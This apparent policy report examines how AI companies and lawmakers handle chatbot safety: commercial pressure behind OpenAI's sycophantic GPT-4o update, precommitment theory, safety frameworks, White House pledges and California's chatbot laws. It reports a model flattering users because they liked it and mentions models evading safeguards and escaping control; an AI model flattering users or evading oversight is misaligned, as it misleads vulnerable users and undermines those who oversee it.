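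The company was under commercial pressure too. In his "Code Orange" message, Turley told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users. That doesn't prove the company traded safety for growth, since a more useful product would also attract people. But in April, the sycophantic HH version had scored better on a similar measure, how often users came back each day.

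Lawsuits and hearings were continuing in October, so fading public attention alone doesn't explain why the company relaxed. OpenAI was still under strong outside pressure for safety, but it now also faced unhappy customers and stronger competitors. It responded by treating age groups differently. Over the following year it added protections for teenagers, and Reuters reported that in January 2026 it was still preparing to allow adult content. Minors who use adult accounts could also see that content, which makes the institute's failed attempts to trigger age prediction more worrying.

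The improvements to the models seem to have outlasted the loosening. A year later, GPT-5.6 Luna had a low rate of unsafe conversations, which suggests that OpenAI did not return to GPT-4o's behaviour, at least in that kind of test. The fall in hotline referrals in 2026 shows that safeguards can also weaken in ways that are harder to notice. OpenAI announced stronger protections that August, and the institute noticed the drop only because it had run the same prompts a few weeks earlier.

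### Whether pressure makes safeguards worse

None of these tests shows that safeguards added under pressure work worse than others. Break reminders and parental alerts did badly in 2026, and both are easy to show to a judge or senator. But lawsuits and hearings had also drawn attention to sexual role-play with minors, and ChatGPT refused it reliably. GPT-5's better treatment of distressed users also followed critical press coverage. The kind of safeguard may matter more than the reason for adding it. Engineers can test a model's replies to thousands of prompts before release, but a parental alert also depends on two accounts being linked and a parent reading the message in time.

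Pressure may have more influence on which harms companies address first. The 2025 assessment of four chatbots found that companies had concentrated on suicide, the subject of the best-known lawsuits, and neglected other conditions. OpenAI's alerts for eating disorders came almost a year after those for self-harm, and ChatGPT never named a hotline in reply to the institute's eating-disorder prompts. But suicide is also the most urgent danger and among the easiest to recognise in a message, so a company might have started there without any lawsuits.

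To find out whether pressure lowers quality, the same testers would have to compare safeguards that followed a lawsuit or hearing with similar ones that didn't. Ratings of whole products are too coarse for this comparison. Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated two versions of Gemini for young people "high risk," the same rating ChatGPT received a month later, after OpenAI had released its parental controls.

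Instagram's 47 features would be a better starting point, because researchers could look up when Meta announced each one, but even that list may be too short. If 24 of the features had followed a hearing, lawsuit or scandal, and two of those worked fully compared with six of the other 23, the success rates would be 8% and 26%. Luck alone would put the first group at least that far behind about 11% of the time. A convincing study would need to test features from several companies, then test them again a year or two later to see which had lasted.

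## Voluntary commitments made in advance

A company could decide how to handle a risk before a lawsuit, a rival's launch or a fall in users puts it under pressure. *Precommitment* means adopting a rule that makes it hard or impossible to choose otherwise later. OpenAI could have used such a rule in April 2025, when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o because users liked it, although some of its testers had doubts.

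### Why sincere plans fail

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody lived there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. Once people have built houses there, however, paying becomes the better choice, and the government pays even if it meant what it announced. People who foresee this build on the flood plain anyway.

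A promise about chatbots can fail in the same way. Suppose a company promises in January not to release any model that flatters its users. By April it has a new model that does, users prefer it in a trial, and a competitor is about to launch. The company can now see in its figures what it would lose by waiting, but it can still only guess at the harm from flattery. Executives who meant the promise in January may well decide this model is an exception.

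In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used a story from Homer as his main example of binding oneself in advance. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. The plan works because the crew have wax in their ears and can't hear the song. A chief executive who can overrule the safety team at any time is more like a Ulysses who can untie himself. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more doubtful about applying the idea to groups, because the people who write a constitution are often trying to bind somebody else. Safety staff who draft a launch rule may likewise be trying to bind a product team that never agreed to it.

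Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) examines how binding oneself changes what other people do. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The kidnapper can't trust the victim's promise of silence unless the victim gives him some hold, such as evidence of a crime the victim has committed. Schelling made the same point about companies, which benefit from the "right" to be sued because nobody would lend money to a company that no court could hold to its word. On this view, the threat of a lawsuit can make a safety promise more believable.

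### When a company keeps its promise

A company that counts only its own costs keeps a promise when

G < d × P,

where G is what it would gain by breaking the promise, d is the chance that someone discovers the breach, and P is the penalty that would follow, including lost trust. Suppose that G is $30 million and P is $100 million. At d = 20%, the expected penalty is only $20 million, and the company breaks its promise. At d = 80%, it is $80 million, and the company keeps it. The tipping point is 30%.

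The condition resembles the earlier rule for when a company adds a safeguard, but a company can control d much more than it can control the chance that a family traces a harm to its product. It can raise d by promising something specific by a certain date or by letting outsiders check, and lower it by promising to "take safety seriously". Lawyers have some reason to prefer vague promises, since states have already sued OpenAI over safety claims that the states call unfounded.

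A company can also openly revise a promise instead of breaking it. If a revision would cost $10 million in lost trust, the company in the example would gain a net $20 million by revising, even when d is 80%. A promise therefore constrains a company only to the extent that it is hard to change, and most AI companies' safety policies are easy to change.

### OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o withdrawal

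OpenAI made several promises in May 2025, after it withdrew the sycophantic update, and outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others. It said it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations, and anyone can read the release notes to see whether it has. It also planned to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch, and the volunteers would presumably notice if that never happened.

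The promise to block a launch over bad behaviour is the most important one and the hardest to check. The public may never hear that OpenAI blocked a model or that managers overruled a warning. The promise also has no threshold. OpenAI committed to acting on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", which is sensible for a fault that is difficult to measure, but someone must still decide how worrying a signal has to be. Executives could discuss the testers' doubts, release the model anyway and say they had followed the new process.

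OpenAI has since reported sycophancy scores in its system card for GPT-5, the safety document it published with the model in August 2025. The main version scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. These scores show that OpenAI now measures sycophancy, but outsiders can't tell from them what result would have stopped the launch.

OpenAI took longer to add emotional reliance to its safety tests. In May 2025, it admitted that its research on the subject was not yet part of its pre-release checks. In October, it said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. This came almost six months after the promise and two months after the Raines sued, so either the promise or the lawsuit could have prompted it.

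The best evidence that the promise affects OpenAI's decisions would be a launch that OpenAI delayed or cancelled because of a model's behaviour, even though users in an A/B test had liked the model. OpenAI could publish such a case without revealing much about the model, and would have good reason to, because it would make its other promises more believable.

### How companies have revised their safety frameworks

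AI companies' most detailed advance commitments concern catastrophes. Anthropic published the first framework of such commitments in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards a model needs before it gains those abilities.

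Anthropic's original policy came closest to a binding commitment. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that the company would stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that a board member wrote that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and that an executive said promises by one company made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

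The old commitment had always included an exception, which Anthropic had already widened once. In the first version, a footnote allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which is much more likely in a market with several fast-moving companies.

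Williams and Freund were at first critical of the 2026 change but came to see it more favourably. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they argue that admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise that the company won't honour. They also accept Anthropic's argument that the old rule created a bad incentive, because a company that must stop work when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. In terms of the condition above, the required pause made G so large that Anthropic might have misjudged the danger to avoid incurring it.

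That is a good argument for candour, but it doesn't make the public safer. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have embarrassed Anthropic. Williams and Freund acknowledge that a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a launch will attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the ninth in under three years. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer can propose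 changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

The policy is stronger on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and show an unredacted copy to at least 200 employees. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These measures increase d, because a breach that 200 people can recognise is hard to hide. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The policy requires an outside review of the risk report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term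 Benefit Trust can also request a review of any risk report, but Anthropic may keep that review private.

Before OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The new version allows it to release a highly capable model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. Safety experts disagreed about the revision, though some praised its clearer risk categories and its attention to newer threats, such as models that evade safeguards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI allows itself an exception based on what rivals do. It can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise, The Decoder reported. OpenAI would make that judgement itself, at a time when it had a strong commercial reason to loosen its requirements.

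Google published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version similarly said that Google's adoption of its own safeguards might depend on other developers adopting theirs. Each company can therefore point to the others as a reason to do less. Each exception may be reasonable on its own, since a company that holds back alone may lose customers to a less careful one without making anyone safer. But if all three companies used their exceptions, a single reckless competitor could be enough for all of them to set aside their commitments.

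### Harms the frameworks leave out

These frameworks have little to do with the harms in the chatbot lawsuits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that contributed to the suicides of one or even fifty teenagers would fall well below that threshold. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. Anthropic likewise limits its framework to catastrophic risks and deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

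Persuasion was the category in OpenAI's first framework closest to users' dependence on chatbots, and the company removed it in 2025. That September, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, mainly to address people misusing a model to change others' beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Both categories would be a poor fit for a lonely user who grows dependent on a chatbot that nobody is misusing.

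There is a reasonable explanation for this gap. A company can correct a badly worded reply about self-harm after release but can't undo a pandemic, so the case for binding rules before release is stronger for catastrophes. In Shavell's model, liability also works badly for catastrophes because a company can't pay for damage greater than its assets. Companies may have expected ordinary testing and the courts to be enough for harms to individual users.

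Even so, many of the procedures would transfer easily. OpenAI could publish a report every few months on how its models handle self-harm and emotional reliance, share the full version with many of its staff, and explain each decision to release a model that did worse than the last. Regular reports would have confirmed or contradicted the Youth AI Safety Institute's finding that ChatGPT named crisis hotlines less often after August 2026.

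### Whether companies kept earlier pledges

The best study of compliance covers an earlier set of promises, which 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company on its public disclosures about eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files someone would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

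A company scored zero here if it had disclosed nothing that earned a point, even if its security was good. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures quiet, so the low scores probably exaggerate how many broke that promise. The scores do show that the public often couldn't tell whether a company had kept it, so d was low.

Chatbot companies' promises to be "responsible" are harder still to check. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. None explained how its commitments affected its chatbot's design or named the person or department accountable for keeping them. The researchers also searched three of the companies' technical reports for words such as "safety", "fair" and "accountable", which made up about 0.4% of the text. That count is weak evidence, because technical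 reports are meant to describe how a model works, and a company could use these words often without acting on them. The failure to name anyone accountable matters more, because an employee responsible for keeping a promise has a reason to object when colleagues ignore it.

Vague terms can also let both sides claim to be right. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety document about the model. Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google had called the March version experimental and said it had kept its commitments. Defining "release" in the promise would have prevented most of that argument.

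### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The accord contained four commitments and no dates.

The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are still voluntary and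 set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The deadlines are an improvement because journalists can ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. But a company could meet all three December deadlines without changing its products, and in 28 days it could do little more than sign a contract and write a plan. The accord would have much more effect if the companies also promised to publish the auditors' findings and respond to them by a fixed date.

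The deadlines refer to model safety in general, so how much they help chatbot users will depend on what the companies put in their minimum standards. Meta, Google and OpenAI all have large numbers of teenage users and could address self-harm and emotional reliance in their standards. Character.AI, which faced some of the earliest lawsuits, did not sign.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei wrote that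 the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" and that Anthropic had acted proactively.

If that is right, the company delayed on its own initiative, which put it at some disadvantage in a race where, by Amodei's account, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. However, Amodei ruled out an incident but did not rule out outside pressure in general. Public concern about AI systems escaping human control had been growing since the summer, and Anthropic had signed the accord two months earlier. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and moved on to the next stage of work as usual. Answering that would require seeing the company's original schedule.

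The delay will probably do little to slow the technology, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they thought their model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). But slowing the technology was not the stated purpose, and six weeks of security work could be valuable even if the next model arrives almost as soon.

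Amodei also announced a rule closer to a precommitment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The forecasters thought this rule would matter more than the training delay if Anthropic kept following it. They thought it could push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, so the company could end it without breaking its word.

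### The legal risk of acting together

A company that promises to hold back loses fewer customers if its competitors make the same promise, because customers can't switch to a less careful company. Each company would still gain by breaking the promise, but none would have to fall behind to be careful. However, competitors that agree to hold back may be breaking antitrust law.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have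 required, and that this makes subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The suit may well fail. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and four executives praising an idea in public on the same day is weak evidence of one. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, which leaves a lawful route to the same result. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

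Even so, cautious lawyers may now advise against joint promises that would be legal. Here the threat of litigation discourages restraint, whereas the Raines' suit encouraged it. The risk is probably smaller for chatbot safeguards than for a general slowdown. If several companies agreed to test for emotional reliance before every launch, they could argue that the agreement improved their products without restricting supply. An agreement to withhold companion chatbots from teenagers would be harder to defend, since it would remove a product from the market.

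### Promises made in ignorance

A company that commits to a safeguard before it understands the risk may choose the wrong one. Suppose that in 2023 a chatbot company had promised to end any conversation that mentioned suicide and show a hotline number. Keeping that promise could have prevented the more specific advice that Stanford's psychiatrists later praised in GPT-5. Anthropic similarly argues that, for catastrophic risks, it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which safeguards will be enough.

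Chatbot companies don't know what the best safeguard will be in two years, which is a strong objection to promising particular features in advance. It is a weaker objection to promises about how they will make decisions, because they already know they will be tempted to release a popular model despite a warning. They can make rules against that without knowing what the warning will be about.

OpenAI could, for example, promise that if the team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour objects to a new version, the launch will wait two weeks while staff investigate. This rule would have applied to the April 2025 update even though OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Some objections would turn out to be mistaken, but the delays would be bearable. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the model's first year, so objections to all five would have delayed launches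 by a total of ten weeks.

A company can follow every step of a procedure and still make a bad decision. In April 2025, OpenAI considered its testers' doubts and launched anyway. A procedure is more likely to change the result if it imposes a delay, requires a written reason or gives the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

Companies also need to correct rules that turn out badly, and they can do so without making every rule easy to escape. A company could promise that any weakening of its safety policy will take effect only 90 days after it publishes the change, and will never apply to a model already in testing. It could still replace a harmful safeguard with a better one immediately, since that wouldn't weaken the policy, but it couldn't relax a rule to allow a launch that the rule was holding up. The company would still decide what counts as a weakening, and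 its board could abolish the waiting period unless someone outside the company had the power to enforce it.

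## Laws, audits and approvals that bind before release

Unlike a company's own promises, a law can be enforced from outside, and it can bind every competitor at once. But some legal rules take effect only after someone has been hurt, while others apply before a product is released.

| Mechanism | What sets it off | Who checks | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California, in force) | Offering a companion chatbot | No one before release; injured users can sue | At least $1,000 per violation |
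| Adam's Law (California, from July 2027): risk assessment | A new or substantially changed chatbot | The company itself | Up to $15,000 per affected child |
| Adam's Law: outside audit | A fixed date, or an update that the company rates as riskier for children | An outside auditor paid by the company | Up to $15,000 per affected child |
| Federal duty of care (proposed) | A foreseeable harm | Courts, mostly afterwards | Damages |
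| Consumer-protection law | A misleading public claim | State attorneys general and the FTC | Penalties and court orders |
| Settlement or court order | A case against one company | A court, regulator or appointed assessor | Further penalties |
| Approval before launch | A request to launch | A regulator | The product stays off the market |

### California's two chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts customer-service bots, some video game characters and some voice assistants. A company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users to a crisis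 service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

Companies cannot offer the product without the protocol, but nobody has to test whether it works. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits with public summaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, but the final law does not require them. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after changes that industry had requested, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature. It is also unclear how far the law covers general-purpose chatbots, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out.

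From July 2027, companies must tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made, but that number won't show how many conversations needed one.

California's second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", is named after Adam Raine, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The company must summarise its test results for each type of harm the law covers, including physical, financial and severe psychological harm, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

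A company that lets children use its chatbot must also limit them by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, switch off push notifications and restrict the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging emotional reliance or flattering the child excessively.

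A "substantial modification" is any update that materially changes how a chatbot functions or performs. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have qualified, and OpenAI would have had a strong legal reason to test it for flattery. The law might not have stopped the launch, though, because the company does the assessment itself and needs no one's approval.

Prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 40,000 children could cost the company up to $200 million, the same loss as in the earlier liability example. Prosecutors have to discover the violation, but they don't have to show that any child was injured, so the company's expected loss no longer depends on a family tracing a harm to its product. Families can sue over actual harm caused by failures in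 crisis response, default settings or the chatbot's behaviour, but not over a missing risk assessment.

Under California's chatbot law, when a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Trying to tell a parent becomes mandatory only once the company knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. This is weaker than the requirement Lecher (2026) described in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which reported that companies would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

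The new law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. California laws normally take effect in the January after signing, but the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. If both dates hold, for six months companies will have no duty under either law to give minors break reminders.

Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, several using SB 243 as a model. According to JCOTS, so many legislators concentrated on minors partly because a White House order discouraging state AI laws made an exception for child safety. Adults get less protection as a result, although several of the wrongful-death claims against OpenAI concern adults.

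### Outside audits and Wood's launch gates

Under Adam's Law, companies need an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. A company that launches its first chatbot after that date needs an audit before the launch. A company also needs one before releasing an update if its own risk assessment shows that the update would make its chatbot more dangerous to children. This last rule does block release until the audit is done, but it also gives the company an incentive to conclude that the risk hasn't increased. Anthropic made the same point about its old promise to pause. A later auditor could question the assessment, but by then the update might have been in use for almost two years.

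Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. Character.AI, which faced some of the earliest lawsuits, never had revenue close to that much, so it would not have needed an audit.

The audit requirements became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the draft of 25 June required annual audits, sent every report to the attorney general and gave researchers access to anonymised data. Under the final law, the attorney general and the public receive only summaries, though the attorney general can obtain a full report "for cause" and must keep it confidential.

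OpenAI negotiated over the bill and supported the final version (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). The public record doesn't show who asked for each change. Compromise may also have been necessary to pass any law, since Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. That bill would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or sexual conversation.

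Steve Wood, whose counts of safety changes appeared earlier, wants regulators to approve high-risk features before children can use them. In his 2026 report, he recommends that Ofcom approve companies' risk assessments in advance, that independent bodies test and certify products, and that the data protection regulator sign off on new uses of children's data. According to LSE, he also wants the UK's Online Safety Act to cover AI chatbots explicitly.

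Wood's own research supports this. He found many announced changes but little independently audited evidence that the new tools worked or that families used them. An approval rule would also reverse the incentive to wait, because delaying a required safeguard would delay the company's revenue.

Wood also recommends removing the *safe harbour* in section 49(1) of the Online Safety Act, which treats a company that follows Ofcom's codes of practice as having met its underlying safety duty. Posos Devrani argues that this turns the codes into "ceilings rather than floors". For example, a code might call for age checks and a reporting button. If a company then discovered that its chatbot grows more dangerous over long conversations, the underlying duty might require it to act, but the safe harbour would let it do no more than follow the code.

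With a safe harbour, a company knows when it has done enough, which matters most to firms that can't afford many lawyers. A narrower safe harbour could keep that benefit while protecting a company only from liability for risks it didn't know about. California chose not to offer such protection in Adam's Law, whose duties add to those under other laws, so a company that passes an audit can still be sued.

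### A general duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to impose a duty of care requiring chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. The advocacy group notes that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for child safety.

Late drafts of California's Adam's Law included a similar duty, requiring companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm to a minor, according to the version history published by CalMatters (2026). Legislators removed that duty, along with punitive damages, before the final vote.

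Unlike a list of required features, a general duty can cover dangers nobody foresaw when the law passed. But companies would learn what counts as reasonable mainly from court rulings, after something had gone wrong, so the duty on its own would work much like existing negligence law. Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposes requiring companies to test their products for risks to minors and publish the results, which is the part of its proposal most likely to change a launch.

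The group argues that under such a law, OpenAI could probably have caught the missing crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens. This is plausible because the Youth AI Safety Institute found the problem with a few hundred prompts. But OpenAI disputes the finding, so regulators would also have to specify how to measure referrals and how many are enough.

Statutory duties also still apply after a sale. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million. A buyer could drop Character.AI's voluntary limits for minors, but it would still have to follow California's limits if it offered the chatbot there.

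### Consumer protection and settlements

State attorneys general and the FTC can already act against companies that mislead the public, which raises the penalty for breaking a promise. Florida accuses OpenAI of leading people to believe that ChatGPT has clinical expertise, and Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI over a chatbot that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry.

The FTC has opened two inquiries. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to report what they had done to evaluate their chatbots' safety as companions and limit harm to children. Such orders collect information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The second inquiry is more threatening. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later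 demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The subpoenas reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so the inquiry could cover both everyday harms to users and the behaviour of advanced models.

Adam's Law makes it harder for a company to reduce this risk by promising less, because any company that lets children use its chatbot must publish a policy explaining how it protects them. If the policy is false, prosecutors have a specific statement to challenge.

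A settlement can set conditions that a single company must meet before it releases a product. In 2019, Facebook agreed with the FTC to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before release, to accept outside assessments and to pay $5 billion. The terms of the Character.AI settlement are secret, so outsiders can't check whether it includes any safeguards. The New Mexico judgment against Meta is public, but its rule on romantic conversations protects only minors in that state.

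### Bills in Congress

None of the main federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. JCOTS describes four chatbot bills and their status as of August. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals on *frontier AI* (the most capable models).

| Proposal | Status | Main provisions | Everyday harms to chatbot users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Introduced | Bans AI companions for minors and requires age verification | Yes |
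| CHATBOT Act | Introduced | Bans advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence | Only misleading claims |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Introduced | Requires crisis referrals and three-hour break reminders for minors; blocks state laws on the same matters | Yes, for minors |
| KIDS Act | Passed the House | Requires parental controls on platforms, and crisis resources and three-hour break reminders from chatbots | Yes, mainly for minors |
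| FRONTIER Act | Revised proposal | Creates a regulator that can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Not its main purpose |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Not its main purpose |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Not its main purpose |

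The proposals on frontier AI contain the strictest checks before release, but a government evaluator could approve a model as safe from misuse in cyberattacks without checking how it talks to a depressed teenager. The White House Accord has a similar gap. The chatbot bills address risks to teenagers more directly, but they mostly require particular features rather than proof that a product works.

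The SAFE BOTs Act could weaken protection in some states. If it displaced California's rules, a reminder every three hours would replace a default limit of one hour per session. The federal rule would then be a ceiling, much like the British codes.

### Utah's staged approval

Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions shows how a regulator can set conditions in advance without requiring proof of safety at launch. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

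These stages depend on the number of patients, not on a scandal or a lawsuit. The state has unusual power here because prescribing without permission is illegal, whereas a chatbot company can usually launch unless a law forbids it.

The numbers limit what the physicians can find. Suppose that each patient gets one prescription and the AI makes a serious mistake in 1% of them. The chance of at least one mistake among the first 100 is

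1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If the AI made such a mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 39% even after 500 patients. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but the test would be too weak for conversations about suicide. A patient count also needs an error limit, so that too many mistakes in one stage stop the next from starting.

A regulator could require safety tests before each new version of a chatbot is released, though reviewers couldn't approve every reply because people expect an answer within seconds. The new version would first have to pass a large set of simulated crises. The company would then open it to a small group of adults, and extend it to teenagers only if the failure rate stayed below a published limit. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the company would need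 about 30,000 conversations. Simulations could supply that many fairly easily, although they would miss some of what real users do.

### Laws also follow scandals

California's two laws were responses to deaths. When Newsom signed SB 243, he referred to "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots*. Adam's Law is named after one of those young people, and *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, quotes Adam's parents in support of the law.

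Legislators were also slower than the company. OpenAI released parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued. Newsom signed Adam's Law 380 days after the suit. The law's main duties start 674 days after the suit, and the first audits aren't due until more than three years after the suit.

The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, followed a similar course. DeepNude, an app that made such images from photographs of women, appeared in 2019. The European Commission still did not include a ban in the Digital Omnibus, a package it proposed in November 2025 largely to simplify digital rules. Within weeks, there was a scandal over Grok's altered photographs on X, and legislators then added a ban to the package. The problem was already well known, but the scandal was probably the immediate cause of the ban, given the order of events and how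 closely the new rule matched the scandal.

The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, applied from 2 December 2026. X had restricted Grok 322 days earlier, so public pressure worked faster on X. But X can reverse its own restriction, which never applied to other companies' apps.

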